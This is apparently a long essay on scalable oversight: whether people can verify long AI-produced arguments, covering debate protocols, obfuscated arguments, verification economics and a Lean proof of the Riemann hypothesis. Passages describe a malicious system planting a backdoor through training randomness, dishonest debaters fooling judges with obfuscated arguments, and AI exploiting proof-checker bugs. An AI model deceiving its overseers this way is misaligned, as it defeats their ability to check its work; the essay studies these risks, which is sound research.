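Paul Christiano sides with Leike. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he claims that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development. The claim is part of a list that he says is mostly stated without argument, so it is more a report of experience than an argued case.

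Christiano was answering item 30 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The item concerns a "pivotal act", a single action large enough to save the world from dangerous AI. Yudkowsky argues that if people can't already perform such an act, an AI system that can must be using facts about the world that they don't know, so they can't use their own knowledge to work out everything its plan will do. In his view, a system whose plans people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than they are in that domain. Item 36 compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century, who wouldn't see why the air comes out cold because the design depends on laws of physics they haven't learned.

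As a general rule this is too strong. A system that could factor 2,000-digit numbers would be far better at factoring than any person, yet people could check every one of its answers. The person from the thirteenth century could switch on the air conditioner and feel the cold air. But Yudkowsky has a better case in item 30, which is about knowing *all* the effects of a plan. Feeling the cold air doesn't reveal what the coolant does to the ozone layer, and chemists took more than forty years to notice what the coolants adopted around 1930 did to it. There may be a certificate that a plan achieves something, but the claim that it does nothing terrible is usually more like the claim about the 200 network settings, which no single example can establish.

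John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks checking is hard even for ordinary purchases. According to *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), someone who thoroughly researched a random object in their house would usually find it worse than it needed to be, in ways they hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. Wentworth also mentions a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. If it fails, a worker who built one small component may not be able to tell whether that component was to blame. And someone who outsources part of an app gets back a large piece of code. Specifying exactly what that code should do, in a form a verification tool could use, may take as much work as writing the code.

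One commenter on the post replies that a buyer doesn't need to find every improvement. The buyer has limited time and wants something that makes life better, which most popular products do. This seems right about refrigerators, and it suggests that the two sides are partly answering different questions. Leike and Christiano mostly ask whether people gain by delegating work they can only partly check, while Wentworth asks whether people notice what is wrong with the result. Someone can gain a lot from a refrigerator with three unnoticed defects. The head of security can't afford even one unnoticed defect in the network if it would cost $98 million, so how far Leike's principle helps her depends on the size of the mistakes she misses as well as their number.

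The overseer can refuse a proposal, an advantage that the examples tend to leave out. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every program, whether it stops. Yet someone who needs a program that stops can reject any that doesn't obviously do so and ask for a clearer one. A proposal that confuses the overseer therefore does limited harm. The dangerous proposals are those that look clear to her but contain a flaw she overlooks.

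Leike concedes that judging whether a signature is genuine is harder than writing your own, and that inputs designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to assess than ordinary ones. A malicious system could plant a backdoor in a new model just by controlling the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would find nothing wrong with the code. If it isn't safe to run a program before reviewing it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw.

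Three years later Leike, now at Anthropic, was more optimistic about alignment overall but reported little progress on this problem. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) says that researchers can still read and understand what their models produce, and that many current methods depend on this. The researchers had spent much of 2025 on overseeing hard tasks without clear-cut answers, with little success. Leike's best guess is that more reasoning doesn't help on the tasks of this kind for which they have reliable labels, so the methods had nothing to improve. If so, the result is little evidence either way about tasks on which a more capable system would reason better.

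A narrower version of this view is easier to defend. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* separates alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods from conceptual research, and is more optimistic about automating the first kind. Similarly, an overseer at a hospital can check an attack on an old cipher by experiment, but not a new patient privacy policy, which she may have to judge on arguments alone.

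### Easy and shaky verification

Economists have begun to treat the cost of checking as a separate quantity. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) propose that a firm can safely automate a task if the machine does it for less than a human's wage and verifying the result costs less than the firm is willing to spend on verification. Neither condition requires anyone to understand how the machine works or to be able to write full instructions for the task.

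They call verification easy when checking is much cheaper than full understanding, and their examples are protein folding and mathematical proofs. It is shaky when the ability to produce something has run ahead of the ability to check it. Here they cite the complex mortgage securities that banks sold before the 2008 crash, and thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. Their basic formula is

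$$\text{cost to verify} = \frac{\text{wage} \times \text{delay before feedback}}{\text{experience}}$$

Suppose the encrypted-file test takes an hour. Finding out whether the replacement cipher will hold for ten years takes ten years, or about 87,600 hours. If the same expert does both at the same wage, the formula makes the second about 87,600 times as expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues explain that the expert's waiting time counts because a firm is paying the expert to take responsibility for the outcome, and the minutes of inspection are a small part of that. They postulate the formula without estimating it from data, so the exact ratio shouldn't be taken seriously, but it is plausible that delay raises the cost of verification.

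Delay is also a different obstacle from length. Once the harm from thalidomide had appeared, the evidence against the drug was not especially hard to follow, but it came too late for the people who had already taken it. Similarly, ten years without a successful attack would be a very short argument for the new cipher, but it would not help a head of security who has to decide by Friday. An overseer can therefore be unable to judge a decision when it has to be made, even if a short justification will be available later. Catalini and colleagues put corporate strategy and economic policy in this category, and warn that a system can score well on quarterly figures there while the real failure stays hidden for years.

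More experienced overseers don't necessarily solve the problem. Experience lowers the cost of checking in the formula, but if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, as Catalini and colleagues suggest they might, a more experienced expert costs more per task than she saves. Firms would then pay for expert checking where failure is expensive for them and skip it where other people bear the harm.

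### Whether the world has short summaries

Wentworth is the main proponent of another reason to expect short explanations, though he may be pessimistic about checking. In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), he hypothesizes that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it. He also hypothesizes that many different kinds of mind will settle on roughly the same summaries, which are also the concepts that people use. One of his examples is the speed of a sled, which can be predicted from a few quantities, such as the sled's weight and the slope of the hill, without tracking the molecules in the snow. In the slides for a talk, he adds that something like this has to be true fairly often for science to work as it does.

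If the hypothesis holds, a million-step analysis of the hospital's power supply would reduce to a few quantities that the head of security already has words for, such as peak load and hours of reserve fuel.

*Natural Latents* (2025), which Wentworth wrote with David Lorell, gives a mathematical version of the second part. Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and someone tosses it 1,000 times. Given the bias, the first 500 tosses provide no further information about the last 500. Either half alone is enough to estimate the bias to within a few percentage points. A variable with both properties is a natural latent.

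Suppose an AI system makes the same predictions but uses an unfamiliar variable, M, instead of the bias. M accounts for everything that connects the two halves, so the halves are independent given M. But each half approximately reveals the bias, and two independent sources can always agree about a quantity only if it doesn't vary. M must therefore determine the bias, so someone could in principle translate from the system's concept to the human one. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the natural latent conditions are necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind.

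The theorem's main limitation for the question of a widening gap is that it requires both parties to make the same predictions. A more capable system is interesting largely because it predicts things that its overseer can't. One commenter on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) raises this objection to the hypothesis itself, arguing that a mind with much lower prediction error than people may need quite different concepts. The theorem does imply that old concepts remain translatable wherever the old theory predicted correctly. So the head of security could keep discussing peak load and fuel with any future system, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that she could translate the concepts it uses to predict failures that surprise her.

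Yudkowsky replied to Wentworth in the comments on the same post that overlap depends on the type of concept. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and least in "reflective" concepts, which depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand", since what is easy depends on who is trying to understand it. Wentworth later agreed that a system wouldn't use that concept internally as a person does, although it might still have the concept for predicting people. He gives Yudkowsky a 10–20% chance of being basically right about natural abstractions. Decisions about fuel reserves look fairly safe on either view. The disagreement matters for a decision about what patients would find acceptable, because that depends much more on reflective concepts.

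Details also don't average out in some of the systems that people most need to oversee. One wrong character in a hospital's program can expose every record, and someone who knows 95% of an encryption key still can't read the files without finding the rest. Engineers design these systems so that small differences have large effects. A summary can also be tiny compared with the physical system it describes and still be long for a reader. A million numbers is a lot to read, though it is almost nothing next to the state of all the molecules in a room.

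### Why noisy problems often have simple models

Research on statistical prediction makes the idea of short summaries more concrete. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr, 2022) studies the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given type that predict almost as well as the best one. If this set is large, they argue, it probably includes a simple model. They prove that it must include one if every complex model has a simple one close to it and the set contains all the models close to one of its members. A practical sign of a large Rashomon set is that several quite different learning methods achieve about the same accuracy.

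In a follow-up paper with Harry Chen, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts with Noise* (2023), they argue that noise tends to make these sets larger. Noise makes complicated models more likely to fit chance patterns in the data, so analysts choose from simpler types of model, and a larger fraction of those do about equally well.

Noise also reduces the accuracy lost by using a simple model. Suppose the hospital wants to predict which patients will return within a month. A complex model captures the underlying pattern perfectly, and a simple checklist matches it for 95% of patients. Without noise, the complex model would be five percentage points more accurate. If chance reverses the outcome for 40% of patients, the complex model is right 60% of the time and the checklist 59%. In a test on 500 patients, the standard error of each figure would be about two points, so the hospital might not be able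 to tell which model was better.

This supports short explanations for decisions that an institution makes by predicting something uncertain from a table of facts, such as whom to lend to or which patients need a follow-up call. A more capable system might not predict these outcomes any better, and the head of a clinic could read the whole checklist. Finding the best simple model can be computationally hard, but the system can do that.

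But what counts as noise depends on the data and on who is analysing it. If a system learned to use information in patients' blood tests that doctors now ignore, some of the noise would become signal, and the system would regain its advantage over the checklist. Good average accuracy may also hide one rare and very serious error. The argument also doesn't cover the lattice attack, where the key either opens the records or doesn't.

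### Deutsch on what people can understand

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can't be in the position of Conitzer's ants on any subject. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if brains are too slow or have too little memory, people can make up the shortfall with pencil, paper and computers, since a brain can in principle carry out any computation that a computer can. If no amount of speed and memory would help, he thinks the suggestion amounts to saying that part of the world has no explanation, which he regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

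Even if Deutsch is right, his conclusion is about what people can understand eventually, and it sets no limit on how many steps that takes. Like the extended Church–Turing thesis, his appeal to universal computation leaves open whether the work takes a reasonable time. The head of security would need about 400 working days to read Mathlib, which is consistent with everything Deutsch says but would make her more than a year late for a decision due on Friday. Computers shorten the work, but if they do the checking for her, she can decide without understanding.

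The claim is still useful for decisions that can wait. A country choosing encryption standards for the next thirty years might reasonably spend five of them training people to understand a new kind of mathematics. If Deutsch is right, humans are capable of understanding it, though the training could still fail for other reasons.

In his earlier book, *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch argues that knowledge grows in breadth, which makes it harder for one person to understand everything, but also in depth, as a general theory replaces many separate ones, which makes it easier. Newton's laws, for instance, replaced unconnected rules about planets, tides and cannonballs. Deutsch thinks the effect of depth is slowly outweighing that of breadth. If so, C, the number of concepts an argument needs in the earlier arithmetic, doesn't have to rise with the capability gap and could even fall. This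 is a real possibility, but the evidence for it comes mostly from the history of fundamental physics, where the search for unifying theories has been unusually successful. An attack on one particular cipher may not follow from any such general theory.

Catalini and colleagues borrow Deutsch's principle that resources are finite only because people lack knowledge. But the scarce resource in their model is the time people have for checking.

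## The view that long arguments can be checked without being read in full

If people have little time for checking, they can spend less of it on each argument. People who hold the third view can accept that the full case for replacing the hospital's cipher runs to a million steps, but they don't think the head of security has to read them all. A rival AI system, rewarded for finding mistakes, can read the argument for her and show her only the step it objects to. How much she can conclude depends on how good the rival is at finding mistakes, and most of the theory is about that condition.

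### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems on a game between two debaters and a human judge. The debaters each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. Only one debater can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If training works, honest answers win, and people can then use the trained system's answers without running the debate.

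"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice says that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The complete case for each destination is a huge tree of points and counterpoints, and the debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters always make their strongest move, the outcome is evidence about which destination has the stronger complete case, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better.

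All this relies on Irving and colleagues' central claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. They regard whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question, but they can prove how much debate adds in an idealised case. They replace the judge with a program whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, and they give the debaters unlimited computing power. This judge can settle questions in NP when given one system's answer and its evidence, and a debate lets it settle every question in PSPACE, the class that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

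Suppose the question is how many primes are below 2^40 (about a trillion). Alice gives a total and a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob identifies a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way. After 40 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 40 additions and one primality test.

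Debate also helps with the claim that none of the 10^60 combinations of network settings lets an outsider read a patient's record. Bob wins if he can name one combination that does, and otherwise Alice wins. The head of security never sees a proof. She infers from Bob's failure that no bad combination exists, which is a good inference only if Bob would have found one that did. A debater with unlimited computing power would have, but a real one would need a way to search the 10^60 possibilities without checking each of them.

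### How few bits a judge can read

Complexity theorists already had a way to check a proof while reading almost none of it. A probabilistically checkable proof is written in a format where any attempt to prove a false statement produces errors almost everywhere. A checker picks three bits at random and tests whether they are consistent. According to the PCP theorem, from the 1990s, every true statement in NP has a proof in this format. In good versions, a false proof passes one test about half the time, so it has about one chance in a million of passing twenty tests, which read 60 bits in total. The checker doesn't need a rival system. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the theorem fails when some steps consult a black box, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can write down, and it treats human judgement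 as such a source. The head of security might use such a proof for the lattice mathematics, where a computer could usually check every line anyway, but not for whether doctors can cope without records for a day.

A judge of a debate can get by with nearly as little reading. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits the judge needs. Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the address of one operation whose result doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, the result and the two inputs. For a computation of s operations, this comes to

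$$\text{bits read} \le \log_2 s + 3$$

A million operations require 23 bits and a billion require 33. Nearly all of these bits specify the address, so the judge checks only one explanatory step.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that if an answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge in any debate must read at least log₂ n bits. They estimate that in practice, for a million-bit input, the judge would need to read around 20 bits however complex the problem is. This is a little optimistic, because 20 is the minimum. If the judge would otherwise need n³ operations, the formula gives 63 bits. That is still very little to read, but these results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and it is an open question whether debates between real language models come anywhere near them.

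### Writing everything out and checking one step

In their 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater must be able to succeed with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computation.

1. Alice writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. Wherever the argument calls for human judgement, Alice predicts what a person would say.
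2. Bob points to one step as wrong, or lets the argument stand.
3. The judge checks that step and nothing else. If the step is right, Alice wins, and if it is wrong, Bob wins.

For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows as T log T, which is not much more than going through the argument once. The number of human judgements does not grow with T, and in this version it is at most one. The judge's other work, which is mostly finding the right place in the argument, grows as l log T, where l is the length of the longest question a person might have to answer. So for a million-step case against the cipher, the head of security would check at most one step and read almost none of the rest, although the case itself would be no shorter.

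Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a contract, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions, so every sentence has to be right. Paying lawyers to read every contract that an AI system drafts in training would be far too expensive. In a debate, a second AI reads every sentence and the lawyers rule on only a few. Once training is over, they suggest running the debate with no human judge and trusting the first system's output as long as the second raises no objection.

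People often disagree, so another version has Alice predict what percentage of people would accept each step. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and predicts that 75% of people would say a certain study has a clear flaw. If Bob objects, a group of people vote, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to 75%. The number of votes doesn't depend on the length of the review, but it grows with the square of K, which measures how much the final answer can shift when all the individual judgements shift slightly. The votes also have to measure the percentage very precisely. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million votes on the one disputed step. The proof works without small constants, and a better analysis might reduce them a lot, but the number of human judgements can still be large even though it doesn't grow with the length of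 the review.

The method also requires the debaters to predict human judgements accurately, and Alice must have enough compute to write a complete argument in human-sized steps. The argument's length is then limited by compute rather than by the head of security's three days, which is a big improvement because a million steps would be no trouble. But the polynomial slowdown from an AI system's reasoning to human-sized steps could make the argument as long as the system's training data, which would be too long for even Alice to write out.

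### Opening only the disputed step

A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), describes a recursive version that leaves most of the argument unwritten. Suppose Alice's argument has 1,000 steps, each too advanced for the head of security to check, and each can be broken into 1,000 simpler steps that the head of security could check. Written out in full, the argument would have a million steps. Instead, Alice writes the 1,000 advanced steps and Bob picks one he says is wrong. Alice expands only that step, which adds another 1,000. Bob picks one of those, and the head of security checks it. Alice has written 2,000 steps instead of a million. With a third layer, she would write 3,000 instead of a billion.

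If this worked, the length of justifications would hardly matter, because each extra layer would add 1,000 steps instead of multiplying the total by 1,000. But Bob has to choose among the advanced steps before anyone has opened them. He can examine every step when Alice writes out all million, but here he has to know which of 1,000 advanced steps contains the mistake, and he may know only that there must be one somewhere.

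### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters could exploit this. For their physics debates between people, they chose judges who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The judges could therefore reason carefully but didn't know the subject well, which is roughly the position of an overseer facing a more capable system. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop dishonest debaters from dodging questions or shifting the meaning of their words. But they couldn't stop obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they studied.

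Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Nobody had factored it when they wrote. Fast tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that RSA-2048 has prime factors smaller than itself. The liar picks a number X and claims that there is no such factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, each time the liar split the range again, they could factor the number.

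Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, who could learn that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. They also describe a general way to defend a false conclusion F. The liar picks a statement A that neither debater knows to be true or false, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows which. The liar can then support each claim in much the same way, using another uncertain statement. After 20 rounds, the debate could have ended at any of about a million claims, exactly one of which is false, and the liar has had to write only 40 of them.

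The judge can't solve this by distrusting all long arguments, because honest arguments can be just as long and dependent on every step. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the opposing debater says it has a flaw but can't say where, and nearly every step that anyone checks turns out to be right. Liars can therefore defeat true arguments if the judge accepts this complaint, and win with false ones if the judge ignores it. The honest debater may have good reason to think that a flaw in the honest argument would be easy to find, but the judge may be unable to check that reason if it comes from experience.

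The experiments are fairly weak evidence about how often this would happen with AI systems. Barnes and Christiano present worked examples rather than a count of wins and losses, and human debaters may be better or worse than AI systems at building and finding such flaws. The theoretical conclusion is clearer. With computationally unlimited debaters, a judge could settle PSPACE questions. Cross-examination, in which a debater questions separate copies of the opponent that don't know how the debate has gone, had extended this to NEXP, a class in which the evidence for an answer can be exponentially long. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class is roughly NP with a checker that can make random choices, so someone could have written out the whole argument and had a program check it. The head of security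 can then still use debate to avoid reading the whole argument, but Alice still has to write it.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes one repair that lets Bob test whether Alice has the knowledge her argument requires. Bob multiplies two secret primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice in which ranges the factors lie. If the copy says it doesn't know, the original Alice presumably didn't know either. The test works for factoring because Bob can easily make a problem with a known answer. It fails for some other problems, such as the hash puzzles that cryptocurrency miners solve, because making a puzzle with a known answer can be as hard as solving one.

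### Giving odds instead of naming the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, removes the need for Bob to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the current version. Alice breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. A human judges the last claim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she was right about its direction, and loses in the same proportion if she was wrong. Similar scoring at earlier steps penalises Bob for estimates that are inconsistent with each other.

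Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and still denies the conclusion. Alice picks one and says Bob's estimate is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. Her average gain is zero, so the obfuscated argument earns her no reward, even though nobody has found the flaw.

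Now suppose that all ten subclaims are true and Bob dishonestly gives the same estimates. Alice knows they are true and gains 0.1 every time. That is enough to tell the two cases apart, but with 1,000 subclaims the gain would be only 0.001, because Bob can deny the conclusion while doubting each subclaim by a tenth of a percentage point. The protocol therefore works well only for arguments that don't depend too delicately on any one part. An argument is ρ-stable if

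$$\Pr[\text{each subclaim's answer changes}] \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr[\text{conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

If a conclusion requires all q subclaims to be true, ρ equals q. If the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is about 4 however many studies there are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a dishonest Alice can't gain on average from an obfuscated argument, even an unstable one. An honest Alice can win if some stable version of the argument exists and she can answer every subclaim in it. In their example, Alice supports a large change to a program with many overlapping tests, so that the case for the code holds up even if Bob doubts any one of them.

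A true argument loses if it has no stable version. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, which is fair if refusing a proposal costs little. But for the head of security, refusing to replace a broken cipher could cost $50 million. The guarantee also holds on average across questions rather than for each one, and it assumes that the final human judgement is sound.

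Bob's workload is another concern. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe it as comparable to Alice's, but their upper bound on it includes the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. The factor is about ten billion for ten subclaims and more than 10^91 for 99. Trained systems might do far better than this bound, but as it stands Alice has to split claims into very few parts at a time.

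The July 2026 revision also corrected the main theorem, which had failed because the original paper defined stability using conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the mistake and repaired the proof by using the probability of each subclaim on its own.

### Arguments like votes and arguments like chains

The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen extended this work in October. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problems. It works for each individual question rather than on average. Honesty is also each debater's best policy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable.

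Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 published studies support a claim. If the majority actually goes the other way, at least 17 of those 66 must be unsound or not support the claim. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a 26% chance of finding a bad one, without knowing which are bad. If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single bad study could reverse the majority, and Bob's chance of picking it is only 2%. The new rules let Bob object that such an argument is too sensitive, and Alice then loses.

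Random checking saves more reading when each subclaim has subclaims of its own. Three layers of 99 give 970,299 claims at the bottom. If the conclusion is false and every layer is like the two-thirds majority, one run of the debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false claim, so about 190 runs would expose the error with 95% confidence. The head of security may not have to judge all 190 claims, because Bob could predict her verdicts and bring her only a claim that she would reject. If every layer is instead a chain in which all 99 links must hold, one run may have only a 1 in 970,299 chance of reaching the flaw, and random checking is no better than reading everything.

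Li and colleagues also prove that this can't be improved much. If an argument has d layers with sensitivity ρ, any method that treats human judgement as a black box needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements, including the ones Bob looks up. In the proof, Bob has no other clue about where the mistake is. A debater who is good at spotting mistakes could therefore do better, but the theory doesn't predict when a debater will have this skill.

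The hospital's evidence that a new network is reliable might come from many separate tests, which is more like a vote. The claim that none of the 10^60 combinations exposes a record is a chain with 10^60 links, and any other claim that nothing at all will go wrong is also a chain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest dividing the work, with formal proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate for those that rest on noisy evidence. That would cover the lattice attack but not a long chain of judgement calls, such as a plan to move forty clinics to a new records system, where every stage has to go right. A computer can't check such a plan, and the hospital can make it more stable only by paying for backups at each stage.

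### Whether checking has to grow with the work

In all these protocols, the judge personally reads a tiny share of a long argument. *The Novelty Bottleneck* reaches the opposite conclusion, that human effort grows in proportion to the work. For a task that consists of E decisions, the paper gives human effort as

$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

Here ν is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning that the AI system can't reliably predict what the person wants. The other terms are the effort per decision needed to verify the output, correct it, and divide up the task. Better systems make the numbers in the brackets smaller, but a task twice as large still takes twice the effort. The paper predicts that effort is either proportional to the size of the task or, if all four numbers are zero, doesn't grow at all.

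This prediction follows from assuming that every decision takes a fixed amount of effort. The paper's simulations make the same assumption, so it isn't surprising that effort in them grows almost exactly in proportion to the size of the task. The number of bits that a judge reads in a debate is the kind of middle case that the paper rules out, since it grows by only one bit when the computation doubles.

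The two sides disagree about whether a person has to inspect a fixed share of the output. The paper assumes this is necessary, except for work that a machine can check. Debate would be another exception, because Bob inspects everything and the person looks only where Bob points. But Bob can point to the right step only by predicting what the person would say about it. Doubly-efficient debate assumes that both debaters can do this, which in the paper's terms means that ν is zero. So the results differ mainly because the two sides make different assumptions about how well AI systems can predict the overseer's judgements.

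For the attack on the cipher, ν is probably close to zero, since whether a key opens a file doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But the design of a new network depends partly on what the staff want. If it involves 10,000 choices, and 1% of them depend on preferences the staff have never expressed, such as which wards can go without records at night, the staff have to answer 100 questions that Alice and Bob can't settle by arguing. A network twice the size would raise 200 such questions.

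One general instruction might settle many of these questions, and the paper accepts that this could reduce the effort considerably. It also says that the most likely way for its conclusion to fail is for AI systems to start learning during a task. If the first choice were certain to need a human answer, the second had a one-in-two chance of needing one, the third one in three, and so on, then 10,000 choices would raise about ten questions, and the next 10,000 would raise less than one more. A more capable system would presumably learn faster, so this part of the overseer's work could shrink as the capability gap widens, unless such systems also take on projects that raise questions nobody has had to answer before.

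## Whether long first proofs become short: evidence from mathematics

The AI system's first argument for replacing the hospital's cipher may run to a million steps, but someone might find a much shorter one later. If most long arguments are long only because nobody has had time to improve them, they pose little problem for an overseer who can wait for a rewrite. Rewriting won't help, though, if the conclusion has no short argument. Mathematics is a good place to look for evidence because mathematicians keep improving old proofs, and because AI systems produced several famous proofs in 2026.

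### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from a known list of exceptions, have real part 1/2. These zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers spread out. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released it only as code in the proof language Lean, with about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

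A prose version of the proof ran to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge first said it was more than 250,000, but three days later he admitted that this was a joke, as Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge also said he had let the Lean version grow as long as possible, since he couldn't produce anything readable anyway, and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

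He was right about that. On 25 November Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, posted *grh-lean*, a rewrite that Sernau had made with colleagues and Claude. It comes in two editions, one for readers and one that is as short as possible. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, gives these sizes:

| Version | Files | Lines of code | All lines | Reduction in code |
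|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 20 November | 175,187 | about 14.7 million | 17.4 million | – |
| Readable edition, 25 November | 801 | 300,000 | 477,000 | 49 times |
| Compact edition, 25 November | 792 | 76,000 | 113,000 | 193 times |

The ratios are correct if the 14.7 million figure excludes blank lines, which seems likely. If blank lines are counted, the readable edition is 1/36 as long as the original and the compact one is 1/154 as long.

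Someone who checked one line of code a minute, eight hours a day, every day, would need about 84 years for the original and a little over five months for the compact edition. Five days of rewriting therefore made the code short enough for a patient specialist to finish checking.

Volunteers had already tried to shorten the proof by cutting unused code, but according to Jay they found that deleting everything the final theorem didn't depend on would remove only about 8% of it. Their trimmed version also never compiled. Almost all of the original was therefore in use, so Sernau's group had to find shorter ways to do the same work. This is fairly strong evidence that most of the length came from how the theorem was first proved rather than from the theorem itself.

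The size of the reduction is less informative, because Alpöge had made no effort to keep the original short. A more careful first proof might have been a tenth as long, and the rewrite would then have shortened it much less. The reduction also gives no basis for extrapolation, because shortening the proof again by the same factor would leave fewer than 400 lines for a theorem that people had failed to prove for more than 160 years.

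Fewer lines also don't always make a proof easier to follow. The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, presumably because people follow an argument more easily with more signposts and smaller steps. A dense line of Lean may contain many explanatory steps.

### What the machines checked

The rewrite was of little use to people who only wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, because others had settled that within a day of the announcement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, explains that eight days earlier the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about such proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers all four.

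A person has to answer the first question, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement, which is about two lines long, is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. A newcomer may find the exclusion of 1 suspicious. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib, the main Lean library, supplies an arbitrary one.

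Experts had vetted this statement as part of Mathlib, and it depends only on Mathlib's definitions. That makes it much easier to trust than the statements in OpenAI's ten results, which rely on many definitions written specifically for them.

Computers can answer the other three questions: whether the code compiles, whether the theorem at the end matches Mathlib's statement, and whether every inference obeys Lean's rules. Lean checks inferences with a small program called the kernel, so a bug in it could let a false proof through. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, and some people worried that an AI system might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen a system attempt this unless someone asked it to.

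Running several checkers by different programmers reduces the risk, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had just written a checker called con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is sound. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland ran it on a fully written-out, 61.6-gigabyte version of Alpöge's proof. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that con-leche accepted the proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds, using 64 processor threads. A separate checker, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 threads.

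The length of the original therefore made the machines' work harder. It hardly mattered to people who wanted verification, since they had two lines to read either way, but it mattered a great deal to people who wanted to understand the result. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### Where the human-readable accounts stop

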